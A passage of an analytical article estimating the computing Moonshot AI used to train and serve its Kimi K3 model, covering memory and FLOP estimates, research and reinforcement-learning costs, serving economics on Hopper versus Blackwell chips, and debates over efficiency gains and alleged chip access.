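- the more exact copy, in four
- two running averages, in two bytes each
- the total of the current adjustments, in four

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 39 terabytes. A full saved copy of the training state was around 28 terabytes, or about ten bytes per parameter, which fits the same list without the current adjustments. Applied Compute used the Adam optimiser. Moonshot used Muon, which needs only one running average, so its total would have been about 33 terabytes at the same precision.

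Even 39 terabytes would fit on about 490 H100s or 280 H200s, and a developer can move part of it to the servers' ordinary memory, as Applied Compute did. The chips also need room for each layer's intermediate results. Feng and Bertoncini found that one simple function inside K3's experts would take up more than 100 GB per chip when each chip handled about 100,000 tokens, while an H100 has only 80 GB. They cut the function's memory use to a sixth by storing only its input and recalculating the rest. A developer whose chips have less memory can also give each chip fewer tokens at a time.

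So the run needs at least several hundred Hopper chips and would fit comfortably on a few thousand. Tencent Technology reports that as early as 2021, Nvidia ran training steps for a trillion-parameter model, with every parameter active for each token, on 3,072 chips of the generation before Hopper.

Speed is a tighter limit than memory. A thousand H100s have 80 terabytes of memory, twice what the training state needs, but at 35% utilisation they would take nearly 11 months to process 15.5 trillion tokens and almost three years to process 50 trillion. Moonshot needed many chips to finish while the model was still worth releasing.

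The model's size does cause trouble when a run breaks down, because saving takes so long. Feng and Bertoncini could write to their shared storage at only 5 to 6 GB per second, so saving 28 terabytes would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. A cluster of 20,000 chips might fail about every two hours, and a team that saved that slowly could lose much of the work done since the previous failure. Feng and Bertoncini made saving 2.2 times faster on one storage system and 4.4 times faster on another by skipping a temporary copy in the server's memory. Moonshot must have solved the same problem, perhaps just with faster storage.

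### K3 beside other models

The same rule gives a rough comparison with earlier models.

| Model | Activated parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5, including K2 | 32 | about 30 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, low | 104 | 15.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3, middle | 104 | 30 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
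| Kimi K3, high | 104 | 50 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | about 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

K3's main training run took between 3 and 10 times as much computing as *Kimi K2* reports for the earlier model's main run, and about 6 times in the middle case. The 20,000 faster chips could repeat K2's main run in five days. K3 probably also took more computing than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which activates 49 billion parameters, unless DeepSeek trained that model on more than twice as many tokens as K3.

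But all three estimates for K3 are below the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two years earlier. K3 has nearly seven times as many parameters as Llama in total, but it uses only about a quarter as many as Llama does to process each token. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 61 trillion tokens to match the computing used to train Llama.

The leading American developers have mostly stopped publishing the parameter and token counts that this calculation needs, so a direct comparison with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol isn't possible, but their hardware gives some idea of the gap. In 2024 the American company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it would deliver about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is about 14 times the middle estimate for K3 and almost 9 times the high one. That figure is the cluster's capacity, not the size of any known run, but American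 companies have built much more since then. K3 was at the frontier in total parameters, at least among open models, but almost certainly not in the computing used to train it.

Tencent Technology's estimate of Moonshot's resources points the same way, though it is in chips rather than FLOP. It puts Moonshot in a similar range to DeepSeek, with no shortage of "several thousand" Hopper-equivalent chips but probably without large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 systems. The analysis offers no evidence beyond general knowledge of the industry, and its estimate is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figure of 20,000 unless much of that cluster was doing other work.

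But Moonshot could have trained K3's base model on a quarter of the reported cluster, provided the chips were not H20s. With 5,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, the main run would take 65 days for 15.5 trillion tokens, 125 days for 30 trillion and 209 days for 50 trillion. The two shorter runs would fit fairly easily into the time between K2 and K3.

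## The computing needed for experiments, reinforcement learning and users

A quarter of the cluster could have trained K3's base model in a few months, but within three days of announcing K3, Moonshot ran short of computing and stopped selling new subscriptions. Besides the main training run, a company like Moonshot needs chips for trial runs and producing training data beforehand, for reinforcement learning afterward, and for running its existing models for customers throughout.

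### Trial runs and synthetic data

Moonshot tested part of K3's design on a much smaller model, Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters and activates 3 billion per token. According to codepointer, Moonshot released Kimi Linear in October 2025 to try out a new form of linear attention. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer gave Kimi Linear the best balance of quality and speed. K3 uses almost exactly that ratio.

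Training one such model takes little computing. Even with a hypothetical 10 trillion training tokens, Kimi Linear would take about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or seven hours on 20,000 of the faster Hopper chips at 35% utilisation. But a developer trains many such models. Moonshot compared K3's recipe with K2's by fitting a curve to each, which usually means training a series of models of increasing size and extrapolating to full size. Some trials also have to be large, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

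Developers also use their chips to generate training data. *Kimi K2* describes a large-scale system that Moonshot used to produce synthetic examples of multi-step tasks for post-training. Moonshot presumably generated at least as much of this data for K3.

### What other companies spend on research

Moonshot hasn't published how it divides its computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the division at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on what the two companies disclosed about their spending on computing for research and development when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

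Denain and Wu calculated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final training runs from the estimated FLOP of each released model. They converted the FLOP to GPU-hours, usually using the H800's 16-bit speed and a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to measure the uncertainty in the result. Because a company pays for training months before it releases a model, they compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

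| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

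These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments probably do less arithmetic per dollar than final runs. Chips sit idle between experiments, and some jobs fail. But spending is the better measure of how long a cluster is occupied, since a company also pays for idle chips and usually can't use them for anything else.

### The same shares applied to K3

Suppose that K3's main run took up the same share of Moonshot's research computing as final runs did at one of these companies. Dividing the estimated length of the run by that share gives the number of days for which research would occupy all 20,000 chips, assuming they are H100s, H800s or H200s:

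| Training tokens | Main run alone | At MiniMax's share | At Z.ai's share | At OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 16 days | 72 days | 132 days | 169 days |
| 30 trillion | 31 days | 139 days | 255 days | 327 days |
| 50 trillion | 52 days | 231 days | 425 days | 545 days |

In the middle case, research would have filled four and a half to eleven months of the year between K2 and K3. With 50 trillion tokens and either Z.ai's or OpenAI's share, a year wouldn't have been enough. These estimates exclude the chips used to serve users.

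The table probably understates the total for a given share. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning and other later training as part of a final run, and they add up the final runs of all the models a company released in the period. The figure for K3's main run excludes K3's later training and the extra pre-training of K2.5, which took about 15% as much arithmetic as the middle estimate for K3.

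On the other hand, Moonshot may have needed fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and use more of its computing for final runs. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Moonshot developed its own form of attention and way of balancing the experts, so it must have done some exploration.

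### Reinforcement learning

According to codepointer's account of the technical report, Moonshot's reinforcement learning for K3 produced nine complete models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort. In agentic tasks, a model works in many steps with tools such as a web browser.

Moonshot controlled effort by limiting the number of tokens for each problem, and a model that went over got a score of −1. Moonshot began training with the highest limit and gradually lowered it to produce the models that think less. The nine models may therefore have come from three long runs rather than nine separate ones.

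Moonshot then merged the nine specialist models into the final K3. The final model wrote its own attempts, and Moonshot compared its probability for each token with that of the specialist for that field and effort level. Tokens earned a higher reward when the specialist gave them a higher probability than the final model did. This kind of distillation uses more computing than training on a fixed set of answers, because the final model has to write new text throughout training and a specialist has to process it.

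For many of the tasks, the model needed a computer to work on, so Moonshot supplied sandboxes, which are small virtual machines isolated from the rest of the system. It had tried lighter containers, but models working aggressively in them crashed the host computers. Across training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes from about 1.5 million starting images, an average of about 34 per image.

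The sandboxes run mostly on ordinary processors, so 51 million of them don't imply millions of GPUs. A sandbox can be idle for about 98% of its life while the model writes its next command. Moonshot's software pauses idle sandboxes so that they use no processor time or memory, and can resume one in 49 milliseconds. Most of the computing goes into the model's writing. *ROSE*, a paper by Gao, Zhao and colleagues from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, likewise finds that writing the attempts takes up most of the training time in agentic reinforcement learning. It proposes borrowing chips from the clusters that serve customers, though there is no evidence that Moonshot does this.

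The computing used for K3's reinforcement learning is unknown, but a hypothetical case shows why it could be large. If the model wrote 50,000 tokens in each sandbox, it would have written about 2.6 trillion in all. Writing each token takes two FLOP per activated parameter and learning from it takes six, so the total would be about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of the middle estimate for the main run.

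Reinforcement learning's share could be far higher in chip time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The hypothetical case would take 3 million GPU-hours at 20% utilisation, 12 million at 5%, and 60 million at 1%, which is four times as many as the main run.

A single experiment doesn't need the whole cluster. Moonshot ran experiments with texts of up to a million tokens on no more than a few hundred chips, partly by alternating the same chips between generating text and training. At 300 chips each, nine such runs would occupy 2,700. Feng and Bertoncini completed 50 steps of reinforcement learning on K3 within a day, but only for one difficult coding task, while Moonshot had to cover three broad fields.

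### Why writing text uses chips so poorly

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can load some of the model's weights from memory and use them on thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to load all the activated weights to produce one token, then load them again for the next.

Reading the model's weights to generate a token takes far longer than doing the arithmetic. Of K3's 104 billion activated parameters, about 49 billion are stored at four bits and the other 55 billion at 16, so roughly 135 GB must be read per token. An H200's memory is usually rated at 4.8 terabytes per second. If one H200 could hold the whole model, reading the weights would take 28 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.2, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

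The remedy is to generate text for many users at once, so that each weight the chip reads serves several of them. This works less well for a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens mostly go to different experts. K3 must process 56 tokens at once for each routed expert to receive one on average. Each user's conversation also takes up memory.

LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running open models, measured about 113 tokens per second when K3 served a single user. Adding a small second model that guesses several tokens ahead raised the speed to about 423. K3 still has to check every guess, but this is faster because it can check several each time it reads its weights from memory. LMSYS reached 2,808 tokens per second per chip when it served many users and used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers.

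### K3 on H200s and GB300s

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* has the most direct comparison of Hopper and Blackwell chips for serving K3. It compares the Hopper H200 with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips connected by fast links.

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | GB300: cost per million tokens | GB300: simultaneous users | H200: cost per million tokens | H200: simultaneous users |
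|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | $0.08 | about 63 | $4.85 | about 1 |
| 110 | $0.13 | about 32 | $4.85 | about 1 |
| 164 | $0.21 | about 5 | $4.85 | about 1 |

The H200 costs between 24 and 60 times as much per token as the GB300, although it costs less per hour, at $1.22 against $2.31. These estimates are for a large cloud company that owns its chips.

SemiAnalysis tests the chips by replaying real coding sessions. Chen and colleagues report that the median turn has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the median session has 65 turns. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the chips can reuse stored results if they have enough memory to keep them. The test demands a lot of memory, and short chats would probably show a smaller gap.

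SemiAnalysis says that it calculates the cost per output token, but its figures are inconsistent with that. Sixty-three users receiving 55 tokens per second each would get 12.5 million tokens in an hour. At $0.08 per million, that comes to about $1, less than half the hourly cost of one GB300 chip. SemiAnalysis presumably counted input tokens as well. The cost ratio between the chips still holds if it counted tokens the same way for both, but the dollar figures aren't comparable with what customers pay for K3's answers.

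Much of the gap probably comes from K3's size. Even at 1.4 terabytes, the compressed model is too big for a server with eight H200s, which has 1.13 terabytes of memory, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes. So K3 needs at least two H200 servers, or three servers with H100s, H800s or H20s, and its parts have to communicate over the much slower links between servers. A GB300 rack has around 20 terabytes of memory and can keep all of this communication on its fast links.

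The same problem affected some Blackwell chips. Chen and colleagues found that K3 didn't fit on one server of B200s, so they had to put different layers on different servers. The second model, which guesses upcoming tokens, didn't work with the layers split this way. K3 did fit on one server of B300s, which have more memory, but there was room for only 3.25 million tokens of stored conversation. Beyond about eight simultaneous users, the server kept discarding results it would soon need again, so it could reuse less than 10% of its earlier work, although 95% was theoretically possible.

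But memory alone doesn't explain why the H200s served only one user. Each token of stored conversation takes about 27 KB, according to codepointer's calculation. After loading K3, two H200 servers would have room for about 1.5 million tokens, or about ten conversations of median length, even if every chip kept its own copy of them. The identical cost at all three speeds suggests that SemiAnalysis had only one H200 result, with a single user, and used it for the whole table. The H200s could well perform much better with a different setup.

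At one user for every two servers, 20,000 H200s would serve only 1,250 people at a time, so Moonshot must have had a more efficient setup if it served K3 on H200s. It designed its own system to avoid repeated work. In an example from the technical report, a coding request adds 4,000 new tokens to 400,000 old ones. Moonshot sends the request to the cluster that already holds the results for the old tokens, so the cluster has to process only about a hundredth of the input. The GB300 is probably much better than the H200 for serving K3, but a factor of 60 is too high for Moonshot's own service.

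### The subscription pause

On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026). Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and were bringing its existing cluster close to maximum capacity (TechNode, 2026). It promised that "all available computing resources" would go to existing subscribers, and said it was adding capacity "at full speed" and would reopen subscriptions gradually as new computing became available (translated by Liu and Zhang in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, 2026).

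Moonshot had run short of capacity before, although it has some interest in describing a shortage as a sign of popularity. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported in March that the supply of K2.5 to business customers had quickly become tight, and that some of them had offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority.

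Each request to K3 also took a lot of computing. According to Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3*, the model would at first use its maximum thinking effort by default, and lower levels would be added later. Users therefore received the longest answers, which require the most computing, when demand was highest.

The main training run was over by then, so Moonshot could have moved the chips from that run to serving customers. Either it did and they weren't enough, or it kept many of them for research. Either way, the company needed more computing than it had, even if the main run had fit easily on the reported cluster.

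Moonshot was the main source of K3 until it released the weights on 27 July. Other companies could then serve the model on their own chips, an advantage of open models noted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. By 30 July several were doing so through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, and charging at least $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Chen and colleagues. Moonshot seems to have brought back its own subscriptions by the autumn, since its *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026), updated on 27 October, lists several levels of membership with access to K3.

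## The view that better methods made the Hopper chips enough

Shortly before Moonshot released K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". After the release, its founder, Dylan Patel, praised Moonshot's small, talented team and said that its research on reinforcement learning, model design and data "helps make up for lot of the compute deficit", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that a "small lab with taste can compress the compute needed" and argued that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate.

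Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, made a similar case before K3's release, in a talk at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. *Why Kimi Built a World-Class LLM* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the talk in detail. Yang said most labs still built on an optimiser from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and attention from 2017. He said Moonshot had developed a replacement for each and tested it on models of increasing size, and that the gains compounded. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) presents the talk as evidence that K3 came out of months of work on architecture and training.

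The best argument for the view is that Moonshot published most of the methods before K3, with experiments, so nobody has to take its word that they exist. How much computing they saved remains uncertain.

Better methods can reduce the number of chips needed by raising utilisation or by letting the model learn more from each FLOP. The savings multiply, so a developer who doubled both utilisation and learning per FLOP would need only a quarter of the GPU-hours.

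### More useful arithmetic per chip

K3 uses 16 experts per token, where K2 used eight, which would normally have doubled the data that each layer sends between chips. Moonshot avoided this with LatentMoE, a technique that Nvidia proposed in January 2026, according to Tencent Technology. K3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, compresses it to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, and expands the combined result afterwards. Each layer therefore sends 57,344 numbers per token in both models (8 × 7,168 in K2 and 16 × 3,584 in K3).

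K3 still generates about 1.5 times as much total traffic per token as K2, because it has 92 layers with experts and K2 has about 60. But K3 also does 3.25 times as much arithmetic per token, so its chips have more to calculate while they wait for data.

Chen and colleagues point out that compressing the data also reduces the experts' arithmetic, so it doesn't make the remaining traffic any easier to fit into the time that arithmetic takes. Widening the inner layer of each expert does make this easier, and Moonshot also did that, going from 2,048 units in K2 to 3,072 in K3. By their formula, the wider layer cuts the ratio of traffic time to calculation time by a third.

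Moonshot also had to keep the load about equal across 896 experts per layer. DeepSeek-V3 balanced its load by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score when the router chose among them. After every training step, DeepSeek's software lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones by the same fixed amount. With so many experts, a fixed amount tends to be either too small to correct imbalances in time or so large that the load swings back and forth.

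K3 uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates the adjustment directly. Suppose a batch has 56,000 tokens. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, so each expert should receive 1,000. For every token, the software takes the 17th-highest score as the cutoff an expert has to beat. For each expert, it then finds the bonus that would have lifted the expert's score above the cutoff for exactly 1,000 tokens, and applies that bonus to the next batch. Sorting millions of scores across the cluster would be slow, so the chips exchange rough counts of how many scores fall into each range.

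The next batch is never quite the same, so some imbalance remains. codepointer describes how MoonEP, Moonshot's software for distributing the experts' work, removes it. When an expert has too many tokens, MoonEP temporarily copies it to a chip with spare capacity and splits the tokens between the copies, so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. Moonshot proved that this is always possible with a limited number of copies, and Rots found a balanced plan within that limit in all 200 of his randomised tests, including cases where every token was assigned to the same expert. He tested the planning but not the transfer of data between chips.

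A third improvement concerns Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the linear attention in 69 of K3's layers. Each of its tables has 128 rows, and each row fades at its own rate, so the model can keep some information for a long time and quickly forget the rest. Updating a table one token at a time is slow on Nvidia's chips because an H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP per second only on special units that multiply whole matrices. Its ordinary cores reach about 67 trillion. Moonshot's software therefore processes 16 tokens together.

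To compare tokens within such a group, the software has to undo some of the fading by dividing by the fraction that remained. In the small test model Kimi Linear, a row could fade almost completely in a single step, and dividing by a number close to zero could give a result too large for the 16-bit format. The model's software avoided this by calculating some pairs of tokens separately, without the matrix units.

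K3 keeps at least e^−5, or about 0.67%, of a row at each token. After 16 tokens at least e^−80 is left, so the software never has to multiply by more than e^80, about 5.5 × 10^34. The 16-bit format goes up to about 3.4 × 10^38, so the multiplier fits and all of this work can run on the matrix units. Rows can still fade to almost nothing within a few tokens.

The third-party notes on *Kimi K3* credit this change with "an order of magnitude of hardware utilization". That may be true of the operation itself, but hardly of the whole training run. Chen and colleagues calculate that processing the tables takes about 0.8 billion FLOP per token, less than 0.4% of the roughly 208 billion K3 needs to make a prediction. Even if all of this processing had run on the ordinary cores, which are about 15 times slower, it would have added only around 5% to the time at peak speed. Delays in moving data could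 make the difference somewhat larger.

Managing intermediate results tensor by tensor, as described earlier, could matter more. If Moonshot had recalculated all of these results, a quarter of its chips' arithmetic would have been repetition. Deciding how to handle each tensor let it avoid much of that without running out of memory when usage peaked.

The combined effect of these methods on K3's utilisation is unknown. Several of them solve problems that K3's design created, such as the extra active experts and the very large number of experts to balance. They may have done more to stop utilisation from falling than to raise it above the 35% of earlier runs. Either way, the difference in training time is modest. With 30 trillion tokens, the main run would take 31 days on the faster Hopper chips at 35% utilisation and 24 days at 45%.

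Moonshot AI also says that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising low-level GPU programs. That would help explain how a company of roughly 300 people managed so much engineering, though it probably came too late to speed up most of the main training run.

### More learning per FLOP

Developers usually measure learning by validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text left out of its training data. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the FLOP, it is twice as efficient.

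The largest gain Yang described came from Muon, a newer optimiser. Adam, the standard one, adjusts each parameter based largely on that parameter's own history. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan published Muon on a personal blog in December 2024. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that, with two changes to make it work in large models, Muon matched the performance of AdamW, a common version of Adam, with about half the computation.

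Muon became unstable as Moonshot scaled it up. The scores that attention uses to compare tokens normally stay below 100, but they passed 1,000 and the loss rose sharply. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head. If that score exceeds a limit, QK-Clip shrinks only the weights that produce that head's scores. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained K2 on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

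K2 was already trained with Muon, which *Kimi K2* presents as one of the model's main sources of efficiency. Muon therefore can't explain K3's improvement over K2, except through a refinement that applies it to each attention head separately. Muon may explain why Moonshot needed less computing than a developer still using Adam.

Adding experts without activating more of them per token also helps. In experiments for K2, Moonshot varied the total number of experts while keeping eight active and one shared. Models with more experts reached a lower loss with the same arithmetic per token, which *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) calls a "sparsity scaling law". DeepSeek-V3 has 32 routed experts for each one it activates, K2 has 48 and K3 has 56. The increase from K2 to K3 is fairly small, so the change probably contributed only a small part of K3's gain.

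KDA seems to improve learning as well as reduce work. Before writing new information into its table, it checks what the table already returns for that kind of input and corrects the difference, which keeps similar entries from piling up and blurring together. Moonshot tested KDA on three artificial tasks: reproducing a sequence in reverse, recalling a value stored under one of many labels, and tracking a stack of items. KDA did at least as well as an earlier method that fades all 128 rows at the same rate, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps.

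Those tasks used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so they are weak evidence about a large model. Kimi Linear was a better test. Moonshot compared its 3:1 mix of KDA and full attention with full attention alone, using the same training recipe. At a length of 128,000 tokens, the mix scored 84.3 against 81.3 on RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts. At a million tokens, it generated text up to 6.3 times as fast, but that benefits users rather than training.

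How much arithmetic KDA saves in training depends on the length of the texts. In the hypothetical schedule used earlier, attention's comparisons between tokens add about 6% to the rule-of-six estimate. With full attention in all 93 layers, they would add about 22%. KDA would therefore save about 13% of the total arithmetic, nearly all of it on the longer texts.

Attention Residuals change how a model combines the outputs of its layers. In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer receives. After dozens of layers, the contribution of any single early layer is hard to pick out. With Attention Residuals, each layer instead takes a mix of earlier layers' outputs and can give more weight to the useful ones.

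Letting each of 93 layers draw on every previous one would require a lot of memory and data traffic, so K3 groups its layers into eight blocks. Layers within a block add up their outputs as usual, and later layers draw selectively on the block totals, the original input and their own block's total so far.

In Moonshot's scaling experiments, this block version matched the loss of standard models trained with 1.25 times the compute. After accounting for the 4% training overhead, the net gain would be about 1.2 times. When Moonshot tried the method on Kimi Linear, scores rose by 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 3.6 on a mathematics test and 3.1 on a programming test.

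Other researchers have raised doubts about the block version. *DepthBench* (2026) tested it in models of 16, 24 and 32 layers and found that it stopped benefiting from added depth. This could matter for K3, which has 93 layers, but the test models were much shallower and K3's blocks may work differently. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) argues that the method loses information whenever it starts a new block, because it resets the running total to zero. The paper proposes a competing design, so its criticism isn't impartial, though the reset is easy to see in the published code. Neither paper shows that the method failed in K3, but both make it less safe to assume that the gain of 1.25 times in Moonshot's experiments carried over in full to a model of this size.

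### The claim of 2.5 times K2's efficiency

Moonshot got its figure of 2.5 times by fitting curves of validation loss against training FLOP for the K2 and K3 recipes. According to codepointer, the curves show that K2's recipe needs 2.5 times as many FLOP as K3's to reach the same loss.

The comparison is in FLOP, so it doesn't account for how fully the chips were used. If K3's design had lowered utilisation from 35% to 30%, it would have cut GPU-hours by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.5. The comparison also covers only pre-training, so the reinforcement learning that Patel praised would be an additional advantage.

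The figure covers more than K3's architecture. Moonshot's model card mentions the gain under "New Architecture", but the abstract of *Kimi K3* credits the architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". If Attention Residuals contributed 1.25 times and the gains multiply, the other changes must account for another factor of two. Part of that comes from KDA and the sparser experts, and part from the training and data, but the published accounts don't separate them.

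The data is the hardest part to interpret. A model can learn more per token from cleaner or more varied text, which is a real gain. But a training mix that happens to resemble the validation text will also lower the loss, without making the model much better at anything else. A better "data recipe" could also include text written by stronger models, and then some of the 2.5 would come from distillation.

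The middle estimate for K3's main run is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If K3's methods were 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, as claimed, K2's methods would have needed about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP for the same result. That is some 16 times the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP used in K2's own main run. A factor of about 6.3 comes from the additional computing and a factor of 2.5 from the better methods.

This assumes that the 2.5-fold advantage still holds at K3's scale. Moonshot read that figure from the two curves at a loss that K2 reached, and K3 went well beyond that loss. The advantage at K3's scale is larger than 2.5 if the curves move apart as training grows, and smaller if they converge.

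### Whether the methods were necessary

On the faster Hopper chips, Moonshot apparently could have trained K3 without the 2.5-fold gain. With K2's methods, matching the middle estimate would have taken 78 days on the full cluster instead of 31, which is still an acceptable length for a main run. Matching the low estimate would have taken 41 days instead of 16, and matching the high one 131 days instead of 52.

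The gain matters much more if Moonshot had less hardware available. On 5,000 of the faster chips, the middle run takes 125 days with K3's methods and would have taken 314 with K2's, nearly the whole time between the two releases. On 20,000 H20s, it takes 210 days with K3's methods and would have taken 524 with K2's, which is more time than Moonshot had. Moonshot also needed the chips for research and experiments, so the saving would have helped even on a full cluster of H200s.

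So Hopper chips were enough, provided they were the faster kind and Moonshot could use a good part of them. The view is less convincing as an explanation of how K3 came so close to the American models. The 2.5 figure is relative to a model that Moonshot released a year earlier, and the other developers also made progress during that year.

genaiassembling describes similar work elsewhere. Qwen3-Next and MiniMax M1 also mix linear and full attention. DeepSeek used a different redesign of attention in V4 to make long texts cheaper, and it has been reworking residual connections too. Moonshot's methods also spread once it publishes them: *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another mixture-of-experts model, describes the use of Attention Residuals with smaller blocks.

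American developers publish much less about their methods than Moonshot does, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot trains more efficiently than they do. Even in K2 terms, K3's middle estimate is only about a sixth of what xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s could deliver in 90 days. Moonshot would have needed a large efficiency lead over its American rivals to close that gap through pre-training methods alone, and a comparison with K2 can't show that it had one.

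K3's design gives some support to the argument that scarcity produced the efficiency. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) interprets the whole model as a series of compromises with limited memory and bandwidth. For example, Moonshot gave up detailed access to individual layers to save memory and narrowed the experts' inputs to reduce traffic. A company with few chips has an obvious reason to conserve memory and bandwidth.

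A company with many chips also has reason to look for more efficient methods. Nvidia, which presumably has no trouble getting its own chips, proposed LatentMoE. Somaia's main example, Mooncake, is also weak. The Decoder describes it as a system for AI training that Moonshot built because it lacked GPUs, but Chen and colleagues discuss it as a way to store and reuse earlier results when serving a model. Mooncake may well show that scarcity encouraged efficiency in answering users rather than in training.

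Yang gave a different reason for working on efficiency. Yang argued that good text is running out, and that a model that learns twice as much from each token can get as much from 5 trillion good tokens as an older one would from 10 trillion. The aim was "raising the ceiling of intelligence itself". Saving money on chips would be a side effect, so a lab with unlimited hardware would have the same incentive.

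Yang also attributed the discoveries partly to having enough computing. 李 (2026), who covered the talk for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports the argument that researchers ten years ago often lacked the computing to test their ideas at different sizes. They can now run a "scaling ladder", a series of progressively larger experiments, and draw firmer conclusions. Scarcity may have influenced what Moonshot worked on, but the company still needed a lot of chips to find out which ideas worked.

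Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the savings. Rots could rebuild K3's architecture from the report, but training it at full size was out of scope. Moonshot's published KDA software covers only the forward calculation, so it can't be used for training as it stands. The 2.5-fold figure comes from Moonshot's own experiments on its own data.

The methods also don't show which chips Moonshot used. The KDA software requires Hopper or newer chips, and Moonshot wrote its matrix calculations so that they don't depend on instructions found only in Hopper. MoonEP moves data over Nvidia's fastest links, so it might work better on a GB300 rack, where those links join more chips. But the eight chips of a Hopper server could also hold a layer's 896 experts, with 112 experts taking up about 7 GB on each chip, and other servers could hold the other layers. A developer with Blackwells would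 have wanted the same improvements. Patel didn't treat efficiency as the whole explanation, and pointed out in the same discussion that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs outside China.

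## The view that newer Blackwell chips made the difference

Chips rented outside China could also be newer than Hopper. A chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, does roughly two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Hopper chip, so a few thousand Blackwells could replace much of the cluster that Bloomberg reported. Several people have said that Moonshot used some Blackwells, but they disagree about which ones and where.

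### The allegation and the reports that followed

Kratsios made the allegation in a post on X on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes him as writing that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed" others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not say where the acquired servers were. The word "likely" indicates that he was inferring their use for training, and the sentence, which Quartz (2026) also quotes, refers to Moonshot's models in general rather than to K3.

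Kratsios published no evidence. The government may have intelligence that it can't release, but outsiders can't assess it. Another senior official made a similar claim about DeepSeek in February, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

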